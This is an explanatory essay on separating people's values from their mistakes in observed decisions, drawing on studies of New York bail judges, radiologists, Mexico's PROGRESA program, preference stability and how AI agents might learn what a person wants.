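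Observers can also ask people directly, which is often the easiest solution. A bank's managers could ask their analyst how many wrongly refused customers are as bad as one missed fraud. Laidlaw and Russell caution that people may judge a choice differently when they read a description of it than when they face it in practice, and that observers often have no chance to ask. Answers are also a form of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. To learn anything from the analyst's reply, the managers have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she prefers.

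This assumption is usually much safer than assuming that she never misjudges a risk, and her answers can be checked against each other. Suppose she says that a missed fraud is 4 times as bad as a wrongly refused payment, and estimates a 20 percent chance of fraud for payments where the true chance is 10 percent. Her values, beliefs and decisions are then consistent, and better predictions would improve her decisions. If she gives the same ratio but her estimates are accurate, she is either refusing too many payments or misdescribing her values, and the bank cannot tell which from its records.

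## What happened when researchers tried to separate values from mistakes in real decisions?

Economists who study the decisions of judges, doctors and governments usually have only the records to work from, whereas a bank can question its analyst. Some of the decisions were probably mistakes, but economists cannot tell which ones from the records alone. Each study has therefore needed an extra assumption, and its results are only as believable as that assumption.

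### Bail and the missing outcomes

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Under the city's system, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, so the decision resembles the bank's. A judge can err by jailing someone who would have returned or by releasing someone who won't.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict defendants' risk of failing to appear in court from information such as their charges and criminal records. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

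Researchers have a harder time telling whether judges jailed the wrong people, because they can see whether a defendant came to court only if a judge released that person. This is known as the selective labels problem. For example, a judge may have jailed a man with a short criminal record because the man said something alarming at the hearing. Even if most released men with similar records returned to court, that does not show that he would have.

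Kleinberg and Lakkaraju's team partly avoided this problem because New York assigns judges to cases almost at random. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the model choose 10 of them to jail. That leaves 80 released, as many as the stricter judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 failed to appear than of the stricter judge's 80, the model chose better, and the researchers didn't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done.

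In a broader simulation, the team had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. They estimated that the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more failures to appear.

Researchers can make these comparisons without knowing how many unnecessary detentions are as bad as one missed court date. A rule that makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other is better however the two are weighed, as long as judges care about nothing else. But a judge may also want to prevent violent crime or keep a parent at home with their children. A model that predicts only missed court dates can then appear to beat judges who were partly pursuing other goals, a problem Kleinberg and Lakkaraju's team called omitted payoffs. The team checked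 several of these goals and found, for example, that the model could also reduce violent crime, but researchers can check only the goals they have thought of and can measure.

Some decisions have too many goals for any single outcome to represent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Johnson and Zhang on who gets priority for housing vouchers in the United States. The priority categories reflect a loose mix of values, including ties to the local community, health needs and old ideas about which poor people deserve help. Even a model that predicted one housing outcome very accurately would leave out most of these.

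Selective labels also remain a problem when testing a new system. D'Amour (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decisions the system is supposed to improve. The paper comments on new statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and tried out in a criminal justice setting.

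### When no payoffs can explain a judge's decisions

Kleinberg and Lakkaraju's team pooled the decisions of all the judges. Rambachan (2022) points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that conclusions about mistakes then depend on assuming that all judges have the same payoffs, that these payoffs don't vary across defendants, and that all judges have equally good private information. Rambachan instead tests each judge separately, to see whether any payoffs could explain that judge's decisions.

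If payoffs could differ for every kind of defendant, they could explain almost anything a judge did. Rambachan therefore assumes that only a few characteristics affect the payoffs directly, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction. For instance, a judge may think it worse to jail a young person than an older one, but may care about an earlier missed court date only because it makes another more likely. The judge may also know things about a defendant that the records omit, provided they affect only the judge's estimate of the risk.

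The test also needs some limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been, which random assignment provides. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 100 defendants of the same race, age group and predicted risk.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released and returned to court | 48 | 75 |
| Released and failed to appear | 12 | 15 |
| Jailed | 40 | 10 |

If the lenient judge had released all 100 defendants, at most 25 would have failed to appear, even counting all 10 who were jailed. The strict judge's defendants are similar, so the same limit applies to them. Since 12 of the defendants the strict judge released did fail to appear, at most 13 of the 40 in jail would have done so, or 32.5 percent.

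Suppose the strict judge also released some defendants of the same race and age group who had worse records, and 40 percent of them failed to appear. A judge with accurate beliefs releases people whose risk is below some threshold and jails those above it. The threshold would have to be at least 40 percent to explain the releases but no more than 32.5 percent to explain the detentions, so no relative weighting of the two errors can explain what the judge did. Private information can't explain it either, because it changes only which people fall on each side of the threshold.

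If a judge passes the test, we can infer a range of possible values from the judge's decisions. Suppose the riskiest group released had a 20 percent failure rate and the limit for the jailed group was 35 percent. The judge's threshold would lie between the two. By the threshold formula, the judge would treat a missed court date as between 1.9 and 4 times as bad as an unnecessary detention.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York between November 2008 and November 2013. They made 243,118 decisions in all, and each made at least 5,000. Even with that many decisions, grouping defendants by their full descriptions would have left only a few cases in each group, so Rambachan used machine learning to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk.

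| Payoffs may depend on | Judges who failed | Judges who failed after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The last column accounts for some of the 25 judges failing the test by chance. Rambachan concludes that at least 5 of the 25 judges (20 percent) made systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants would fail to appear.

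In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) repeated the test with other outcomes, which partly addresses the problem of omitted payoffs. When they counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a bad outcome, at least 64 percent of judges failed the test. When they let judges put separate weights on missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime, at least 20 percent failed. They also looked at the judges who failed the original test before the correction. With payoffs that could depend on race and age, they had to set aside about 31 percent of the median judge's decisions for the rest to make sense.

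Where the data were informative enough to tell, the judges who failed had responded too little to the difference in risk between the riskiest and the safest defendants. Rambachan gives a hypothetical example of this mistake, in which someone estimates the risks for two groups at 67 and 33 percent when they are really 80 and 20 percent. Each judge's largest violation involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the defendants in between, every judge passed.

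The test cannot detect every kind of mistake. A judge who estimated every risk at twice its true level, like the bank that exaggerates fraud, would still rank defendants correctly and pass.

Judges could also fail the test without making any mistakes, if the exclusion restriction is wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig's example is a defendant's family circumstances, which the data do not include but which a judge may learn about in court. A single parent may be more likely to miss a court date because of childcare, and a judge may also think it worse to jail a parent. Such a judge would be right to release some parents who are riskier than the childless people in jail, but would appear to have misjudged the risk. The results are also about bail decisions made before New York substantially changed its rules in 2019.

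Passing the test doesn't show that a judge has good values either. Rambachan lets payoffs depend on race, so a judge who jails Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants can pass. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studied the same courts and found that two-thirds of the gap between the release rates of white and Black defendants remained after accounting for differences in risk. It found evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race as a signal of risk. A machine that inferred payoffs from these decisions could learn the bias as if it were a legitimate value.

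Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who failed with an algorithm. When the algorithm took over only the riskiest and safest defendants, it did at least as well as the judges, however bad an unnecessary detention was assumed to be relative to a missed court date, and up to 20 percent better on a cautious measure of social welfare. When it took over all their cases, it could do up to 25 percent worse. It did no better than the judges if an unnecessary detention was assumed to be between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date. In that range, the judges' values may have been close enough to the policymaker's, and their private information useful enough, to outweigh their mistakes.

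Judges in many places now see algorithmic risk scores, which makes their decisions harder to interpret. Raji and Liu (2025) write in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that most studies treat a judge's willingness to follow a score as fixed. They suggest that it may rise as judges see scores more often, and fall as they see more errors or too many high-risk warnings. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw scores only for even-numbered cases. Suppose a judge in such a trial follows the scores only after seeing them in more than 60 percent of cases so far. The trial would find that the scores had no effect, though the same judge would follow them if every case came with one. Anyone inferring the judge's values from these decisions could wrongly conclude that the judge rejected the algorithm's priorities.

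### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Doctors who see similar patients often make very different decisions. Researchers usually attribute this to preferences, such as how much a doctor worries about missing an illness. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tested this explanation on radiologists who check chest X-rays for pneumonia at US veterans' hospitals. The study covered more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows. Given the same patients, a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates would diagnose pneumonia in 8.9 percent of them, and one at the 90th percentile would diagnose it in 12.3 percent.

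Selective labels are a problem here too, though a milder one. A patient whose pneumonia the radiologist misses will usually get worse and come back, so Chan and colleagues counted a case as missed if the patient was diagnosed with pneumonia within the next ten days. They could not directly observe false alarms, because a patient who never had pneumonia will also seem to recover after treatment.

An example with three radiologists, who each see 1,000 similar patients, shows how the two rates can separate skill from values.

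| | Diagnosed | Missed | Diagnosed plus missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Radiologist B | 120 | 5 | 125 |
| Radiologist C | 120 | 15 | 135 |

The last column is the number of patients who really had pneumonia plus the number of false alarms. If hospitals assign patients almost at random, all three radiologists should have about the same number of real cases, so any difference in this column comes from false alarms. B therefore raised 35 more false alarms than A and caught 5 more cases.

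If A and B are equally skilled, they differ only in their thresholds. B accepted 7 extra false alarms for each extra case caught, so B must think a missed case is at least 7 times as bad as a false alarm. A could have made the same trade and didn't, so A must think it is at most 7 times as bad.

C raised 45 more false alarms than A and missed 5 more cases. A's results are better however much C dislikes missing a case, so C must be less skilled at reading X-rays. Chan and colleagues found this pattern in the real data, where the radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases.

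Chan and colleagues estimated that radiologists, on average, considered a missed case of pneumonia about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. This helps to explain why less skilled radiologists diagnose it more often. They are more often unsure what an X-ray shows, and if they think a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, they should diagnose pneumonia more often when in doubt. Two radiologists with the same values can therefore have different diagnosis rates if their skills differ. The researchers attributed 39 percent of the variation in diagnoses to skill, and SIEPR's summary puts the figure for missed cases at nearly 80 percent. A hospital would gain less by setting the same diagnostic threshold for everyone than by improving its radiologists' skills.

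The estimate of 6.7 depends more on assumptions than the finding about skill does. Working out C's values requires knowing how many more cases C would miss by raising fewer false alarms, but the data contain only one pair of rates for each radiologist. Chan and colleagues filled this gap by assuming that the radiologists' information about each patient followed a normal distribution. Rambachan's method avoids such assumptions but produces ranges instead of single estimates. Rambachan also notes that medical studies like this one assume that a missed case is equally bad for every patient, but a radiologist may worry more about missing pneumonia in a frail 85-year-old than in a healthy 40-year-old.

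The method also assumes the radiologists' beliefs are correct, so if they all overestimated how common pneumonia was, the error would appear in the model as a stronger dislike of missed cases.

### What an anti-poverty program valued

Governments also make decisions that mix values with beliefs about results. A program may favour one group because its members benefit more, or because the government cares more about them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, tried to separate these reasons in PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty program that began in 1997. The program ranked households by a poverty score and paid those above a cutoff an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20.

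Björkegren and colleagues model a household's place in the ranking as depending on

w × (b₁Δ₁ + b₂Δ₂ + b₃Δ₃ + a)

Here Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the program's effects on the household's consumption, its young children's sick days and its older children's missed school days. The policy's weights on these effects are b₁, b₂ and b₃, and a is the value of giving the household money regardless of these effects. The welfare weight w measures that kind of household's priority in the policy.

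The researchers could estimate the program's effects because the government had introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages out of 506, and the others joined later. On average, the program raised consumption by about 15 percent and reduced sick days by 0.165 per child, but had almost no effect on school attendance. The effect on consumption was larger for indigenous households.

With a fixed at 1, the estimate of b₁ was 6.07. Suppose the program raises the logarithm of consumption by 0.25 in one household and by 0.10 in another. Leaving aside health and schooling, the expression in brackets is then about 2.5 for the first household and 1.6 for the second. If the policy ranks them equally, the second household's welfare weight must be about 1.6 times the first's.

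As in the bail study, Björkegren and colleagues needed an exclusion restriction. If every characteristic that affects how much a household benefits could also affect its welfare weight, w, the weights alone could explain the whole ranking. They assume that fine details of a household's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affect how much it benefits but not how much weight the policy gives it.

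The researchers applied the method to the ranking of 7,767 households, and then to a revised poverty score from 2003. They also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about who should get priority. In the table, a positive number means extra priority or weight. The numbers are in logarithms, so 0.10 is roughly 10 percent.

| | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied welfare weight, 1999 | Implied welfare weight, 2003 | Residents' stated weight |
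|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| One more household member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

The program's ranking favored indigenous households, but it implies that the program gave them about 17 percent less weight than other households. They benefited so much more from the money that they would have ranked even higher with equal weights.

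This result depends on how the researchers measured benefits. In their main analysis, they treated a 10 percent rise in consumption as equally valuable to poor and richer households. When they instead valued every extra peso equally, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, although it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone suggests. The data on who received the money can't show which measure is right, because choosing between them requires a judgment about what money is worth to people.

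The method may recover values that nobody held. The program's designers classified households as poor or not poor by their income, then used statistics to approximate that classification from characteristics such as housing materials and occupation. The resulting score predicted poverty and took no account of how much each household would benefit. Björkegren and colleagues describe their results as values consistent with the policy, and accept that policymakers with mistaken beliefs about the program's effects might want to change the policy after seeing those values.

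Policymakers may also care about something nobody measured, such as how needy a household is. If needier households spend more of the money on food, researchers using the method may wrongly infer that policymakers value food consumption rather than helping the needy.

Despite these limits, the method can help a government that is still choosing its policy. Björkegren and colleagues calculated that if PROGRESA had aimed only to improve schooling, it should have favoured smaller and richer households, and missed school days would have fallen from 0.169 to 0.146 per child. If it had aimed only to improve health, sick days would have fallen from 0.645 to 0.600. Officials may find it easier to choose between results like these than to say how much a day of school is worth.

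### How much of a utility function did they recover?

| Study | What it recovered | Whose values | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues | No cost ratio; evidence that a model could reduce one error without increasing the other | All New York bail judges together | Judges care about little beyond the outcomes studied |
| Rambachan | A range for each judge's cost ratio, or proof that none fits | 25 judges, one at a time | Only a few known characteristics affect payoffs |
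| Chan, Gentzkow and Yu | A cost ratio of about 6.7 on average | Radiologists at veterans' hospitals | A particular statistical form for what radiologists know |
| Björkegren and colleagues | Five welfare weights and three weights on outcomes | A government program | Fine details of household make-up don't affect welfare weights |

These are small parts of a utility function. A bail decision, like the bank's, has only one ratio to find. When Rambachan lets payoffs depend on race and age, each judge has four, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and age (over 25 or not) in the data. The ratios don't show how the same judge would weigh a prison sentence against a fine, or what the judge wants outside court.

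Estimating even these few numbers required an unusual amount of data. Rambachan had at least 5,000 decisions of the same kind from each judge, and used other judges' decisions about similar defendants to help fill in the missing outcomes. Most people never produce such a record of their own lives. Someone deciding whether to have a hip replaced may face that choice once or twice, and no one randomly assigns that decision to similar patients instead.

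## Does a person have one stable utility function to find?

Rambachan's bail data covered five years, and a test of each judge's payoffs over that period has to assume that the payoffs stayed the same. Economists usually assume this. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, cite the best-known argument for it, which George Stigler and Gary Becker made in 1977. They argued that a theory explains very little if economists can attribute any change in behaviour to a change in taste, because it can then account for anything.

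That is a good reason for economists to be reluctant to explain behavior by changing tastes, but it is not evidence that tastes don't change. If someone's payoffs vary from year to year, or with the wording of a question, a machine could learn them perfectly from one set of choices and still be wrong about the next.

### How steady are measured preferences?

Researchers study whether a person's preferences are stable by measuring them twice, or in several ways, across a group of people and calculating the correlation between the results. A correlation of 0 means one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means someone in the top half on one measurement has a two in three chance of being in the top half on the other.

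Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, 109 of whom repeated the measures six months later (*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, 2017). Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people (*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, 2025).

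| Type of measure | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Correlation with others of the same type (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking how willing people are to take risks | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Asking how often they do risky things | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Tasks such as choosing between lotteries | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures, so someone in the top half on one measure has about a 55 percent chance of being in the top half on another. Frey and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between stated willingness to take risks and behaviour in tasks, which makes that chance 52 percent. By the benchmarks in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5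 or more, and a measure should correlate with itself at about 0.8 on retest.

These differences can affect people's savings. The law requires financial companies to assess a client's risk preference before selling certain products, and they often do this with questionnaires. A company that used lottery choices instead would rank the same clients in an almost unrelated order.

Measures of time preference, or how strongly people prefer a reward sooner rather than later, seem to agree better. Meier and Sprenger offered people at a free tax-help centre in Boston 22 choices between $50 and a smaller, earlier payment of $14 to $49. One in ten participants received what they had picked in one of the choices. Over two years, about 1,400 people gave usable answers, 203 of them in both years. Among those 203, answers correlated at about 0.5 from one year to the next, and 43 percent switched to the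 earlier payment at the same amount both times.

*Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* found similar retest correlations for time preference, between 0.52 and 0.59. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, a study of 97 people, two new measures correlated with a standard questionnaire at 0.76 and 0.57. But people weigh a reward against a delay in all three measures, so these are more alike than a question about daring and a lottery.

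### Error or a change of mind?

A low retest correlation may mean that people changed, or that they misread questions and guessed. Comparing retests at different intervals can separate the two, because real change builds up over time, while random error affects even an immediate retest. The reliability column in the table shows how much of the difference between people is left once Bagaïni and colleagues remove the random error. For tasks it is a quarter, so two sessions close together would correlate at only about 0.25 even if nobody's preferences had changed. Stated willingness to take risks is much less noisy, and its correlations fall substantially as the interval grows, so some of that change is probably real. Stated willingness is most stable in middle age.

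Random error also weakens the correlation between two different measures. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If we correct for unreliability, using the six-month correlations in the table as reliabilities, the correlation of 0.06 between stated willingness and tasks rises to 0.06/√(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.11, which is still very low. Frey and colleagues made this correction for each pair of measures and found that the gap between self-reports and tasks remained. They caution that the method overcorrects when a measure is very unreliable. In the larger analysis, differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed.

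The measures therefore seem to measure different things. Skill with numbers can affect choices between lotteries, and how often someone drives dangerously depends on whether they own a car. Smoking was the most reliable of the self-reported habits, at 0.91, but this is partly because it is addictive, and a habit can be very stable even if the person would like to quit.

Participants let Meier and Sprenger see their tax records, so the researchers could look for events that might have changed people's preferences. People whose answers changed were no more likely than others to have had a change in income, employment or family size, so the researchers suggest that much of the instability may be error. The correlation of 0.5 was also higher than they had predicted from their estimate of how randomly people choose. These results are what we would expect if most people's time preferences held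 steady for a year and a one-page test measured them imperfectly. But tax records don't show everything that might make someone less patient, such as a bad diagnosis.

Combining many measures reduces the noise. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference, and people's scores on it six months apart correlated at 0.85. This is strong evidence that something about people's attitude to risk is stable. The factor accounts for about 19 percent of the variation across the 39 measures, but little or none of the variation in the tasks. A machine that learned only from people's choices between lotteries would mostly miss it.

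### Are preferences made up when someone asks?

Some psychologists think that people often have no ready preference to report and instead construct one when asked, using the question's wording, whatever comes to mind and how they feel at the time. Frey and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why tasks agree so poorly. Some tasks describe the odds and others let people discover them by trial and error, so each may bring different thoughts to mind. Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layers that experience keeps reshaping, including experience with AI systems.

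In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, a lakeside cabin is already worth either 10 or 0 to a weekender who has never thought about it, and judgment reveals which. If preferences are instead constructed when someone asks about them, the weekender might picture a log fire when one friend asks about a "cosy" weekend and boredom when another asks about being stuck indoors, and might sincerely arrive at a different payoff each time. A machine that learned from these answers would be learning partly from how the friends worded their questions.

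Economists can reply that people's choices are fairly orderly. In the Boston study, 86 percent of participants never contradicted themselves by taking a smaller early payment after refusing a larger one, and the overall pattern of answers was indistinguishable between the two years. These results rule out pure whim, but someone could construct a preference at the first question and stick to it for the rest of the page.

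A better test is whether people become more consistent when they reconsider their choices. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They then showed the students which choices conflicted with standard axioms of rational choice and let them revise their answers. The revised choices were, on average, more consistent with almost all the axioms. Some students may have changed their answers only because a researcher had pointed out a problem, and even a consistent preference can be newly formed rather than one the person already had. But a choice that someone stands by after seeing the conflict is a better guide for a machine than their first reaction.

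### Welfare when choices conflict

If someone's choices still conflict, an observer who wants to help them needs a way to decide what is good for them. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that doesn't require the observer to find the person's true preferences first. They separate the options from the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time of day or the way a form presents the options. Let C(X, d) be what the person chooses from a set of options X under conditions d. Then x is unambiguously better than y if

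y is not in C(X, d) for any d and any X that contains both x and y

In other words, the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose someone can choose between a payment on 1 July and $50 on 1 August. If they decide in January, they will wait for the $50 unless the July payment is at least $45. If they decide on 1 July, when the payment is immediate, they will take $38 or more.

| July payment | Choice made in January | Choice made on 1 July | Unambiguously better |
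|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Wait | Wait | $50 in August |
| $40 | Wait | Take it | Neither |
| $48 | Take it | Take it | $48 in July |

The rule gives a range of $38 to $45, whereas a standard model would give a single number. Bernheim and Rangel allow the observer to narrow the range by discarding choices when there is separate evidence of a mistake, such as the person misreading the dates. Impatience alone is not such evidence, so the rule does not automatically favor the person's January choices.

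The word "never" makes the rule hard to apply when people make random errors. Someone who picks the wrong option 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten repetitions of the same easy choice. An observer who applied the rule literally to a long record of real choices would find hardly anything unambiguous. The observer must first estimate and remove the errors, which requires the kind of assumption about behaviour that the rule was meant to avoid.

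### A platform that sees only engagement

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model what can go wrong when a company learns from the choices of someone in conflict with themselves. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

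Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and who looks at a series of items such as posts or videos. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v on average. The time spent on an item could have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. The item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call p the content's "moreishness".

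The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. The impulsive self then keeps the user on the platform for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to visit at all. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

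Let v = 2 and W = 1, and suppose the platform starts with p = 0 and q = 0.9. It can make its content more moreish or keep it interesting for longer.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Much more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.947 | 19 | 19 |

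Two of these versions produce sessions of 19 items, but one is worth 1 to the user and the other is worth 19. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it can change only p, sessions will lengthen until p reaches 10/11, when they average 20 items and give the user zero utility. If p rises any further, the user will suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p varies, the content with the highest engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

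Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose v is 2 + 0.4p instead of 2. Raising p to 0.5 then increases utility from 10 to 11 and the average session from 10 items to 11, so engagement is a good guide to utility up to that point. As p rises further, sessions keep getting longer but their utility falls, reaching zero when they average almost 24 items.

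Kasy objected that social media algorithms maximize the company's payoffs instead of the public's. In this model, the platform aims only to benefit its users but still harms them, because it mistakes engagement for what they want. A charity that built a browser plug-in to reorder the same posts would make the same mistake if it inferred what users want only from clicks and viewing time.

In the model, the platform does learn something when a user quits, because the reflective self makes that decision. But this happens only after visits have lost all their value, and it depends on users predicting their own behaviour accurately. A user who thinks p is 0.5 when it is really 0.95 expects a visit to be worth 9, so they keep coming back. Their sessions average 29 items, the longest so far, and have a utility of −9.

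Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. They could not have learned this from session data, and a user who thinks their reflective self is too strict might reject the assumption.

### Programming an agent to choose

People can now express their reflective preferences by giving instructions to an AI agent, a system that acts on their behalf. In the 2026 Empiricrafting interview, Alex Imas described an experiment that he and a colleague were still running. They first measured participants' preferences, including time preferences, with the standard tools of behavioural economics. They then told participants that an agent would face the same choices and asked them to program its preferences. The agent's choices had real consequences.

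Participants gave the agent what Imas called aspirational preferences, the ones they would like to have, rather than the ones they had just shown. He said these are generally "more wholesome and socially positive" than the preferences people act on in the moment. For example, people want to read better information than they do, and want an agent to encourage them to see their friends. Imas gave no figures, so it is unclear how large the difference was or how many participants it applied to.

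Participants may also have tried to describe their real preferences and failed. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between lotteries and wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an AI agent, which then chose for them between new lotteries. On average, their choices conveyed their preferences better than their prompts did.

Random error could also explain some of the difference. If people's time preferences correlate at only about 0.5 from one year to the next, their instructions to an agent will not perfectly match their earlier choices, even if they are trying to copy them. The researchers could measure this variation by having some participants make the choices themselves twice, without an agent. Random error and clumsy wording would not easily explain a consistent shift towards patience, so the direction of the differences will matter more than their size.

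If the result holds, it could change markets as well as individual lives. Imas suggested that economic outcomes might be very different if agents bought and bargained according to people's reflective preferences. He also imagined someone with an addiction using an agent until they developed the preferences they had given it and no longer needed its help.

### Which preferences should a system learn?

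Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, argues that economists' theory of delegation wrongly treats the person who delegates as a single self. Even if an agent is perfectly faithful, its owner still has to decide which of their selves it should serve.

The answer depends partly on what the system is for. A supermarket deciding how much ice cream to stock should learn what people buy, including purchases they later regret. An assistant that does someone's weekly shopping has more reason to follow the list they wrote on Sunday than to reorder the snacks they bought late on Friday night. Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, similarly distinguish the long-term preferences people express from the immediate desires they often regret, drawing on psychological research.

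However, reflection does not always improve a person's values. Seth Benzell, who interviewed Imas, pointed out that people sometimes run into a burning building to save someone, and that an agent might talk them out of it. Imas agreed that people's reflective preferences may be less empathetic than their immediate ones. People may also set goals for an agent that they would find miserable to live with, because someone planning on Sunday can forget how tired and hungry they will be when they shop on Friday.

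A system could learn both sets of preferences and act without asking only where they agree. In the payment example, it could wait for the $50 whenever the July payment was below $38, take the July payment whenever it was $45 or more, and ask the person about anything in between. The person will give one answer in January and another on 1 July, so someone has to judge when the system should ask.

Some aspirations are too unformed for a system to learn. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which a person gradually comes to value something they understand only partly at first. A teenager who takes up the violin can't yet say what playing well will mean to her. She finds out by practising, being disappointed and changing her mind about what she wants. The paper warns that an AI system could interrupt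 this process by turning her vague interest into a goal and a plan before she has formed a preference.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three coauthors go further, arguing that preferences summarize human values poorly because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Someone may refuse a drink because of the taste, a promise or their religion, and what a host should offer next depends on the reason. They also argue that some values may have no common scale, so a person who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine need not be irrational. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, as we expect doctors and teachers to do, and that the people affected agree on those standards.

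In their draft statement *Better AI and Institutions via Thick Models of Choice*, Edelman and Tan make a related criticism of microeconomics and game theory, which they say leave out people's shared values, norms and beliefs. They accept that this simplification made the mathematics tractable, but think that problems in AI and institutional design now reveal its limits.

Reasons matter for any system that has to act in new situations, because it may need the reason for a choice to predict that choice. But standards for a role don't remove the need for trade-offs. A bank and its customers might agree that it should treat them fairly and protect their money, but the bank would still have to set a threshold for refusing payments, which means weighing the harm of blocking legitimate payments against the harm of allowing fraudulent ones.

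A utility function can also be a useful model even if nobody has one in their head. Google Maps' route function recommends better routes without representing why anyone prefers them. A model that infers wants and biases together, like the one in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), doesn't have to treat every choice as evidence of what someone values. That model also remains uncertain when several explanations fit. In one of the paper's experiments, people saw a character go to a doughnut shop more often than to the alternative. They considered how well the character planned ahead, so they did not simply infer that the character valued doughnuts most.

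A utility model can also assign a range of exchange rates to a pair of values instead of a single rate. Suppose the bank's managers, after careful thought, can say only that a missed fraud is between 4 and 9 times as bad as a wrongly refused payment. Under the threshold formula, a machine can then approve payments with less than a 10 percent chance of fraud, refuse those above 20 percent, and send the rest to a person. For a choice between music and medicine, the range might be so wide that the machine would have to send every case to a person.

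## How well do current AI systems learn what a particular person wants?

Kevin Bryan told Justified Posteriors in mid-2026 that none of the major language models is even designed to work differently for different users. They store a few notes about a user and look them up later, but nobody retrains the model for that user. Developers want their models to keep learning from each user after release, which is known as continual learning, but Bryan said they can't do it yet. He therefore thought the need for human judgment was still a real constraint.

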